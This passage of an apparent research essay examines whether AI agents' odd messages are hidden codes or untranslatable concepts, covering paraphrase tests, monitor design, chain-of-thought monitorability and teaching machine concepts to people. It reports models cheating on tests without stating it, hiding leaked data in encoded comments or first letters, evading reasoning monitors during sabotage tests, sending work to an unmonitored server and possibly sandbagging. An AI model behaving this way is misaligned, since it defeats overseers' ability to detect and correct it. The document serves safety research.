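These results are good evidence that neither model relied much on a hidden code when doing mathematics, but they would be weaker evidence if the paraphrases preserved such a code. Suppose a model stores one bit by choosing between a numbered and a bulleted list. If the paraphraser always turns numbered lists into tables and bulleted lists into paragraphs, the bit survives. Roger tried to prevent this by having the paraphraser choose its words partly at random and follow standard formatting rules. Paraphrasing might also destroy only part of a code. If it destroys only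 a fifth, and performance falls in proportion, the code could improve performance by up to five times the difference between the two copies. A difference of one percentage point could then mean that the code adds as many as five.

A code might also have helped the model learn during reinforcement learning, even though a copy can later perform well without it. Roger thinks this would still be surprising.

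A drop in performance would be harder to interpret than no drop, because the paraphrases might be in a style that is hard for the base model to learn. In one variation, Roger made the paraphrases less consistent in style, and the models trained on them did worse, especially the small ones. When he deleted random words from the reasoning, removing 5% lowered performance slightly and removing 20% lowered it much more. But the drop was about the same whether he deleted words from the originals or the paraphrases, so it may only show that damaged text is hard to imitate.

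Rewording the text while the model is still reasoning has a similar problem. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7%. Both experiments also used mathematics problems, on which a model has little to hide, so a model that wrote openly in them could still use a code when it has a secret.

Liu and colleagues offer a cheaper test that doesn't require retraining. They measure how probable the model's answer is after its original reasoning, then change the reasoning and measure again. Let *a* be minus the logarithm of the original probability, and *b* the same quantity after the change. They calculate three scores:

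- Necessity = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), when the model has to answer without reasoning.
- Paraphrasability = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), when another model has reworded the reasoning.
- Substantivity = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), when reasoning about an unrelated task, of the same length, takes its place.

If rewording lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the Paraphrasability score is about −0.91. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score almost as low, −0.83, even though the model will still nearly always give the same answer. An overseer should therefore look at the probabilities as well as the scores.

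Liu and colleagues expect the following pattern:

| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Encoded in the wording | positive | negative | positive |
| Done internally behind irrelevant text | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Made up after the answer | near 0 | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction |

To check this, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to have each fault. One learned to reason in a fixed codebook, one learned to write about an unrelated task before giving the right answer, and one received the answer in advance. Each score picked up the fault it was meant to detect. The signs of encoding were clearest early in training and sometimes faded later, so a single test at the end could miss them. They also warn that removing or replacing the reasoning may disrupt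 some models more than others simply because those models are less used to such changes.

Their codebook model shows that rewording a message can't reveal why it is in code. The model learned to imitate encoded examples and was trained without a monitor, yet its messages depended on their exact wording as much as those of a model that was hiding something would. Alien content could produce the same result, because a paraphraser can preserve only the meaning it recognises. If the paraphraser replaced KQZEM with "unusual load", the receiver would lose the signal even though nobody had hidden it.

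Ordinary language can be sensitive to wording too. 1a3orn replied to the commenter that "robust" and "reasonable" already mean different things, and a plan can be one without being the other. A careless paraphrase removes such differences, but one careful enough to keep them may also keep hidden information. The loan summaries that conveyed an applicant's nationality through a warm or cold tone might still convey it after rewording, because a good paraphrase keeps the tone.

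### Combining the results

The tests are more informative together, because the explanations that agree on one prediction often disagree on another:

| Test | Hidden plain content | Alien content | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the sender a monitor and a secret | more odd text, unless the sender always hides | no change | no change |
| Require plain language | little loss, if the sender states the secret | large loss | usually little loss |
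| Supply a key or examples | the right key works at once | slow improvement | nothing to learn, or one entry per abbreviation |
| Examine the sender's internal state | familiar words that the visible text omits | a stable, active structure with unstable labels | nothing more that the receiver uses |
| Check the training record | often rewards for evading a monitor | no such reward needed | no such reward needed |
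| Reword the message | receiver does worse | receiver does worse | no change for idle filler |

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine results. We start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by how likely that explanation made each result, and rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the grid's overseer finds that an odd string doesn't change when the agents know someone is watching, and that plain language makes the receiver much worse at its job. All the inputs in the next table are assumed for the sake of the example, not measured:

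| | Hidden | Alien | Residue or shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of no change under observation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a large cost of plain speech | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| Final probability | about 1% | about 25% | about 74% |

The products add up to 0.291, so the probability of alien content, for example, is 0.072 ÷ 0.291, or about 25%, which is two and a half times its starting value. Residue is still the most likely explanation because it started eight times as likely as alien content. If both tests had given the opposite results, with more odd text under observation and little loss from plain speech, hiding would have risen to about 52% and alien content would have fallen to about 2%.

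Multiplying the two chances assumes that the results are independent once we know which explanation is true, but they may not be. A careful hider might show no change under observation and also leave its secret out of plain messages, which would make plain language appear to hurt performance. In the most extreme case, with the individual chances still at 0.3 and 0.1, every hider that shows a large performance drop also shows no change under observation. Both results would then occur for 10% of hiders instead of 3%, and the final probability of hiding would be about 3%.

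The inputs themselves matter more. If the overseer thinks that any agent capable of hiding in this grid would hide carefully, she might put the two chances for hiding at 0.9 and 0.8, the same as for alien content. The same results would then leave hiding at 20%, alien content at 20% and residue at 60%. The two tests can't rule out hiding unless she has some reason to think that the sender would hide carelessly.

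### When a sender hides content nobody can translate

The calculation treats hiding and alien content as alternatives, but a message can involve both, as when the grid agents encrypt KQZEM. If the agents use fresh random shifts for each message, the engineers see a different string each time. The cipher then hides the fact that the agents are repeating a signal, which the engineers could easily understand.

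A key would reveal the repetition, but not what the signal means. Once the engineers have the shifts, they can see when KQZEM appears, and their predictions of what the receiver will do might jump from 50% correct to 60%. They would then have to study the occasions one by one, and might need months to reach 80%. An overseer might think she had solved the problem if she saw the jump, or forget that someone had been hiding the signal if she saw only the slow improvement.

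We can add this mixed case to the Bayesian example with a starting probability of 1%, taken from residue. We assume a 0.3 chance of no change under observation, as for hiding, and a 0.8 chance of a large loss from plain speech, as for alien content. These numbers are assumptions too. After both results, the mixed case has a probability of about 0.8%, compared with about 1% for hiding plain content. It started ten times less likely but ends almost as likely, because plain speech should cause a large loss when the content has no plain version.

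Hidden content can also be mixed in with residue. Suppose a model writes "marinade" 1,000 times, and only 10 of those uses carry a message. If it doubles its secret uses when it has something to hide, the total rises to 1,010, an increase nobody would notice. Removing all the odd words from its reasoning might also have little effect on its average performance. The overseer would do better to test individual passages and choose tasks where a secret would make a difference.

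A monitor can make an alien signal harder to understand without giving the agents anything new to encode. Suppose the grid agents used to send KQZEM with a rough English note, such as "strange load in the north, rerouting". The operators then penalise notes that sound alarming, and the agents learn to send KQZEM alone. The engineers could not understand KQZEM before or after the change, but the penalty removed the note that would have helped them. If the operators drop the penalty and retrain the agents, the note may come back, but the engineers would still have to learn what KQZEM means.

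## Why monitoring suits concealment and fails on untranslatable content

An overseer who thinks the grid agents are hiding something will want to treat them as opponents and choose checks that still work if the agents try to get around them. This approach is adversarial monitoring. It assumes that:

- the message has a readable version;
- the sender reacts to being checked, either because it plans around the monitor or because training rewarded whatever got past one;
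- finding the key or blocking the channel solves the problem.

All of this is true of the message WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD, which means "the audit starts Monday". The agents use a cipher only because someone reads what they send. If the overseer blocks every message in cipher, the grid loses nothing, because the agents can still report faults in plain English.

### Checks that follow from the assumptions

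If a message has a readable version, someone outside the agents' arrangement can look for it. That reader should be independent of the sender, because a copy of the sender might understand the cipher but have the same reasons to conceal its meaning. The reader doesn't have to be more capable than the sender. Korbak and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used less capable language models as monitors, with instructions but no special training. They suggest letting monitors question the agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the resulting reasoning can make it easier to monitor.

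Checks on a sender that reacts to them should be unpredictable. If the overseer closely examines one message in twenty, chosen at random, and the agents hide something in 60 messages, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of examining at least one of the 60. If she examined only Monday's messages, the agents could wait until Tuesday to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a reaction in the model, which was released in September 2026: just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which sometimes let it escape notice.

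The overseer can also compare what the agents write with what they do. If they write about routine maintenance while deleting records that the audit will cover, she knows they are leaving something out, even if she never finds the cipher.

Finally, she can rewrite messages before delivering them. The receiver then gets the meaning in her words, and any code that depended on the original wording is lost. An honest sender loses nothing if the new words mean the same. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again. An agent reporting an ordinary fault can reword its report.

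### Training a paraphraser to break a code

Rewriting a message can close the gap between what the receiver and an outsider get from it, either by helping the outsider understand or by ruining the message for both. Anwar and colleagues wanted a paraphraser that would close the gap only by helping the outsider. They trained a small Qwen model to rewrite the reasoning of the coin-tracking model with four codewords. They rewarded the paraphraser when the gap was small and penalized it when its version changed the receiver's answer. The outsider, or sentinel, was a model that had learned no codewords.

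For comparison, they trained another paraphraser without the reward for closing the gap. Only the paraphraser with that reward made the text much more useful to the sentinel while keeping it useful to the receiver, and it nearly eliminated the gap. We'd expect this if a code has a readable version. But they tested only one simple code, and the training required access to the receiver and the correct answers.

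Some hidden content survives paraphrase. For example, a loan summary can present the same facts favourably or unfavourably, and a trained model could still decode which reading was used every time after either of two paraphrasers had rewritten the summary.

A translator of this kind may become important if models stop writing readable reasoning by default. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what developers would need in order to argue that a model is safe based on its reasoning. They might have to intervene in training to keep the reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it into text a monitor can read.

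### Why rewarding clean-looking reasoning can teach hiding

It is tempting to reward a model for reasoning that looks clean. Suppose a programming model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning:

| What the model does | Tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| solves the problem honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
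| cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty removes the reward only for cheating that the monitor can detect. Honest solutions and silent cheating both still earn full reward, so if the model solves 2% of the problems honestly and cheats silently on 10%, training has five times as many chances to reinforce the silent cheating. The model can therefore learn to cheat without stating its plan.

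Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this problem by using a less capable language model to monitor the reasoning of a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making its program quit before all the tests had run or by having tests skipped. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that when models exploit flaws in their rewards, their reasoning often shows it, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more than one that sees only actions. When OpenAI penalised the model for stating its plan, the model stopped doing so but kept getting around the tests. The penalty had removed the evidence that made the cheating easy to spot, though Biddulph may be right that the remaining text contained no hidden plan.

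Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct ways training can affect the reasoning. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may influence the ratings that later models learn from. Developers may also use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't set off the monitor.

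Showing the reasoning to users would let more people report problems, but Korbak and colleagues worry that it would pressure developers to make the reasoning look safe. They make no recommendation either way. They also acknowledge that training the reasoning directly might teach a model to reason in safer ways, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of readability for a large improvement in behaviour.

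### GPT-6 Astra and the rule against grading reasoning

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that since its first reasoning models the company has tried to avoid rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning. He argues that training that rewards only the outcome gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. He says OpenAI hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users mainly to protect it from such training pressure.

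The rule has not always held. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that it accidentally showed the reasoning to graders, the models that score attempts, during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning.

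Astra's reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much.

In the tests, Astra performed a task and Sol, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the testers might put a hint in the task and ask Sol whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

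When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote at length, though not in every test. On some health questions, a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that didn't rely on the change.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated earlier models' weakness at this as reassuring. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one test, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about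 something else. In its reasoning, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it still gave the right answer.

The passage about the desk probably isn't a code. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and a model can recall a name without writing anything. OpenAI also found that Astra can do much more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason in writing. Trying to decode the text would therefore miss most of what makes Astra harder to monitor, because the missing reasoning was never written down.

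OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much control over its reasoning. This control grew during reinforcement learning, apparently without any grader rewarding it. Leaving the reasoning ungraded removes one known reason for a model to hide things, but Astra's case suggests this isn't enough to keep the reasoning informative. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, which developers often have to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

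Astra's design has raised a further concern. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more computation without writing text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but the experts worried mainly about later models.

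### Treating an unfamiliar signal as a secret

Suppose the overseer now uses adversarial monitoring on KQZEM VJJOB TXLAV NHWGC, the signal for a pattern in the meter readings that engineers have no words for. Her independent readers look for a codebook that doesn't exist, but they can't prove its absence, because they would also fail to read a good cipher. She may keep adding more capable readers and longer searches without getting any closer to knowing whether the message is a cipher.

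Surprise checks don't help either, because the agents send KQZEM whenever the pattern appears, whether or not anyone is checking. An overseer who already regards them as opponents may mistake this consistency for disciplined concealment. If she rejects the message and asks for another, the agent sends KQZEM again because it has no other way to report the pattern, and this may look like defiance. She may then stop believing the agents' English reports, even though they are honest.

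The false alarms also make real concealment harder to catch. If KQZEM sets off 200 alarms a month and a cipher sets off one, engineers will start to assume every alarm is KQZEM. They might exempt strings like it from review, and a sender could then hide a real secret in one.

Blocking KQZEM would stop any harm it might do, but the grid would also suffer the failures that KQZEM prevents, because a plain message can't fully replace it. The overseer might accept those failures if she thinks a hidden plan could do more damage, but they wouldn't be evidence that the agents had been hiding anything.

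### A readable note that leaves out what mattered

The operators could instead reward the agents for messages that a monitor rates as clear. The agents might learn to write "heavy load in the north, rerouting", which the monitor would rate highly because it is fluent and often true. But sometimes the pattern appears when the load is light, and then the note is either false or missing. A receiver that gets only these notes will not prevent every failure.

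The agents might also move the signal somewhere else, such as into the length of the pause before each note. The operators would then have taught honest agents to hide that they were signalling.

A paraphraser trained like Anwar and colleagues' could cause a similar problem. It might replace KQZEM with "reroute power now". A sentinel that read this would make the right decision and the receiver's decision wouldn't change, so the gap would close. That translation is good enough if the receiver uses the signal only to reroute power. But if the receiver also uses it to choose which lines to protect, and training never tested this, the paraphraser could drop that information without losing reward.

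Rewriting can damage even content that everyone understands. When Anwar and colleagues had a model rewrite loan summaries heavily enough to disrupt codes in formatting and word choice, a separate check by the same model found damaged content in 16% of the new versions. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, which made them twelve times as high. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". A reader can find these mistakes by comparing the two versions, but couldn't check a paraphrase of KQZEM that way without already knowing what KQZEM meant.

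An AI monitor might not need a paraphrase. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that researchers could study whether AI monitors understand reasoning that people can't. A monitor trained on enough grid data might learn when KQZEM should appear and raise an alarm when an agent misuses it. That would be useful, but people would have to judge the monitor by its record, because human language would also lack the words to explain its alarms.

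### What watching actions can prevent

The overseer may be able to prevent harm without understanding the agents' messages. She can block any command that would overload a line or shut down a hospital, whatever the agents' reason for sending it. This works equally well against a secret plan and a mistake about an alien category.

There is some evidence for this approach. OpenAI concludes from its tests that, for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, highly destructive actions would expose a model even without access to its reasoning. In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to do a real programming task in a simulated copy of the company's systems while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. Astra was fairly good at evading monitors that had access only to its reasoning. It almost never evaded a monitor that also had access to its actions and was tuned to catch as much as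 possible, even if that meant false alarms.

Astra's actions were also easier to monitor than Sol's overall, partly because Astra was worse at hiding information. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly, for example in the first letters of lines or in image data. A later model may be better at hiding information, and so harder to monitor.

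Actions can also look innocent. In one of the sabotage tests, Astra sent a model's work to an unmonitored server, but presented the change as a small permitted test and carried on with its legitimate work. The specialised monitor saw everything but didn't find it suspicious.

Failing to act is even harder to judge. A model that deliberately does badly at safety research produces the same poor results as one that lacks the ability, and OpenAI says actions alone can't conclusively distinguish the two. The overseer has the same difficulty if the grid agents miss a failure they could have prevented.

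With alien content, even a visible action may be impossible to judge. Suppose the agents respond to KQZEM by cutting power to a small town for an hour, and no larger failure follows. The cut may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Engineers could test this by replaying the event in a simulator without the cut. A long record of correct decisions would also be a good reason to trust the agents in similar conditions. A rule against cutting power to towns would protect them but might one day lead to a larger failure. To judge a new kind of cut before it happens, the engineers would have to know what the agents had noticed.

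## Learning a machine's concepts

To judge an unusual power cut before it happens, the engineers would have to recognise the pattern behind KQZEM themselves. A better search for hidden meaning won't teach them to do this, because even the best codebreaker produces a sentence in words people already know. Someone looking at an X-ray for the first time has a similar problem. The fracture is visible, but she sees only grey smudges until a radiologist has taken her through enough examples. After that, either of them can say "hairline fracture" and the other knows what to look for.

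Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing some words to give machines human concepts and others to give people machine concepts. Chess players already have words like "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once, but Hewitt and colleagues expect people to need new ones to discuss AlphaZero's play.

A useful word is general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the precise position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is likewise too exact, and the remark that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone predict or control its play.

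A new word also discourages people from assuming they already know the machine's concept. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a made-up name would have reminded people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. If the engineers called KQZEM "storm", they might overlook the clear days on which it appears.

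A machine may outperform people by using concepts they lack or, as Schut and colleagues point out, just by calculating more. Better performance therefore doesn't necessarily widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Some people expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems better than people will widen it, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. Researchers have to find out in each case whether there is anything to learn.

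### Training a new word into a model

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the rest of the model receives this list whenever the token appears. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token and adjust only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless the new token appears.

Each training example pairs a request containing the word with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training changes the word's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

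To control the length of responses, Hewitt and colleagues replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's model Gemma never kept to the required length with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word.

The researchers also trained Gemma on another new word, this one for requesting varied answers. For the training examples, a stronger model wrote several different answers to each question, and the preferred answer always came later than the rejected one. To test the word, they had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8 ÷ 9)^10 ≈ 0.69). Without the word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word in the request, its guesses varied more and it was much more likely to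 find the number.

Length and variety are human concepts. To get a concept from the machine, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested with "extremely" before the word, and 3.2 to those requested with "extremely not". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But the word worked with "not" even though no training example had used it that way, which suggests that people can combine new words with ordinary ones. People can also use this word without knowing what makes Gemma score an answer highly, though they would have to study the answers to find out.

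### Asking the model for a definition

One shortcut is to ask the model what its new word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) with seven words, each trained on 2,100 examples of a concept such as flattery, wrong answers or single-sentence answers. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing Gemma's average down to about two sentences.

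They then replaced each word with Gemma's own description of it and measured the effect again, a check they call plug-in evaluation. To produce the long descriptions, they had Gemma answer twelve questions about each word and a stronger model summarise the answers as an instruction.

| What the request contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| the trained word | 92% |
| a long description based on Gemma's answers | 83% |
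| the best one-word synonym Gemma gave | 39% |
| the first synonym Gemma gave | 25% |

The long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but some of the synonyms were strange. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they mean the same thing to models but not to people. Another example is "unrivaled", which moved Gemma's answers a quarter of the way towards flattery.

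The shortening depends on which odd word is used. When Gemma was asked for "a record answer", the average length stayed at 42.8 sentences. "Lack" may also be less mysterious than it seems, since a person might guess that an answer lacking something is short. In any case, brevity is a familiar idea and only the word for it is unfamiliar, which is the mildest of the four grades of unfamiliarity.

The follow-up also includes a concept for which people have no ready word. The researchers trained a new word to ask for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With the word, 67% of answers met this standard, compared with 28% when the request came with five examples instead. The word therefore means something to the model, but a person who reads two answers has no obvious way to tell which one Gemini would rate as more probable. People can use the word to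 get such answers without learning the concept.

### How AlphaZero's ideas became chess lessons

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

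They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so each position comes with a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. For each concept, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal states such that

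*v* · (state in the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (state in the rejected line)

at every step. They also kept *v* as simple as possible, so that it used few of the network's numbers. Suppose a toy state has only two numbers. The preferred line goes through (5, 2) and (6, 1), and the rejected line through (3, 2) and (2, 4). The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps, 5 against 3 and 6 against 2. That number might measure something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as how freely its pieces can move.

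This method produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and directions that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a student network could learn each one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and then chose moves in others. To separate learning the concept from learning chess in general, the researchers trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That copy improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

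To test whether a concept was new, the researchers compared how well they could reconstruct its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Schut and colleagues also found signs that AlphaZero had concepts new to humans. In one late layer of the network, the representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, while those of the same number of positions from human games varied in 7,857, even though the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied. But a direction is not necessarily a concept, and the novelty test shows only that an idea is poorly represented in a collection of games. A player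 may have understood the idea without ever getting the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or gave them a definition.

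| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One concept involved a bishop move that provokes the opponent into pushing a pawn. The push weakens the protection around the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero can later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

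The scores are less conclusive than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. That would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, far too large to be luck. But this standard error doesn't seem to fit their own counts. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles across the 13 concepts, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker.

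The study also had no human control group. A copy of the student network trained on random positions, but no grandmaster did the same. The players may have improved because they learned the concepts, or because the lesson prepared them to look for surprising moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues accept the second possibility, though they argue that players this strong already look for such moves. The puzzles in the final test may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles between the stages at random. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test would help to separate these explanations.

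The scoring could also understate what the players learned, because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. After the lesson, players often mentioned that move in their comments but then played a different one.

Nobody managed to put the concepts neatly into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They also admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, as the beginner learned to read X-rays. So people may be able to learn a concept that has no compact description yet, and the engineers may be able to learn KQZEM before anyone can define it.

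Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were easy to teach, so their study provides almost no evidence about concepts that people can't learn. They looked only for simple directions in the network. At the teaching stage, they dropped the 97.6% of candidates that another network failed to learn from examples. Failing that test doesn't show that people couldn't learn a concept, and many of the dropped candidates may have been useless or already known.

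The drop in scores on two concepts doesn't show a limit on what people can learn either. For one of them, AlphaZero's moves favored space on the board over winning back material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle. Each stage had only four puzzles, so one or two unlucky choices could turn a gain into a loss, and the players had limited time. Lessons can show that people are able to learn a concept but not that they are unable to, because a better lesson might have worked.

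### When a new word repays the effort

Suppose the engineers can already describe one of the agents' signals in 60 words. They could instead spend 500 words teaching each other the concept and then refer to it by a single new word. Each use saves 59 words. After eight uses they have saved 472 words, slightly less than the lesson cost, and after nine they have saved 531. The new word therefore repays the effort at the ninth use. In general,

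uses needed = length of the lesson ÷ (length of the description − 1), rounded up

A word for the position of the chairs around one table would fail because, even if the lesson took only 100 words, nobody would use the word often enough to save that many. Whether a concept is worth learning also depends on the person. A control-room operator who sees the signal every day should learn it, but an inspector who reads five reports a year is better off with the 60-word description.

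The calculation assumes that the concept stays the same. Retraining may give the agents a different code, as when Chauhan and Bera's vehicles failed to understand observers from other training runs. The engineers need only a new dictionary entry if just the symbols change, but they need another lesson if the agents start to rely on a different pattern. If this happens after every eight uses, each 500-word lesson takes more words than it saves.

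The most important benefit of learning a concept is more accurate judgement, which a word count doesn't measure. The 60-word description may be right in 80% of cases, while an engineer who has learned the concept is right in 95%. If a wrong judgement can black out a town, the lesson may be worth its length the first time an engineer uses it. For KQZEM, the comparison of lengths hardly matters, because the exact rule might take 200 pages and nobody would read it during an emergency. The engineers can either learn the concept or act without it.

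### Naming something nobody understands

When every lesson fails, or the engineers need to act before they have learned the concept, they can fall back on what Pierucci and colleagues call designation. Designating a representation means specifying which internal structure is under study, for example by giving its coordinates or a procedure that finds it. Researchers can do this without interpreting the representation, which would mean saying what it means in human terms.

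Suppose the engineers locate the structure in the sending agent that produces KQZEM and name it G-17. They can measure how active it is each hour, and they can strengthen or weaken it to see how it affects the receiver. Pierucci and colleagues suggest also mapping how such a structure relates to others. The engineers might find that G-17 is more like the agent's state during a line fault than its state during a heatwave, or that combining two other structures reliably produces it. Even with these findings, they would still be unable to say what G-17 represents.

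To check whether G-17 itself causes these effects, Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing two statistical explanations. In the first, the changes come only from general disturbance of the network. The second adds an effect specific to G-17. If the results are 20 times as probable under the second explanation, they favour it by a factor of 20. This number doesn't show how large the effect is, so the engineers have to measure that separately.

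Designation can support safety claims about the conditions the engineers have tested. Suppose they activate G-17 in 3,000 simulated situations, drawn at random from the grid's normal operating conditions, and the receiver never overloads a line. They can then say with 95% confidence that G-17 leads to an overload in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one overload. They can also set an alarm for unusually strong G-17 activity, or switch G-17 off if tests show that the grid works without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin on a similar basis for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

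The 3,000 tests don't cover a kind of emergency that the simulator leaves out, and the engineers can't predict what G-17 will do in one because they don't know which features of the situation affect it. They also can't say that the whole agent is safe, since other structures may have the same effect. If they switch G-17 off, another part of the network might take over its role after further training.

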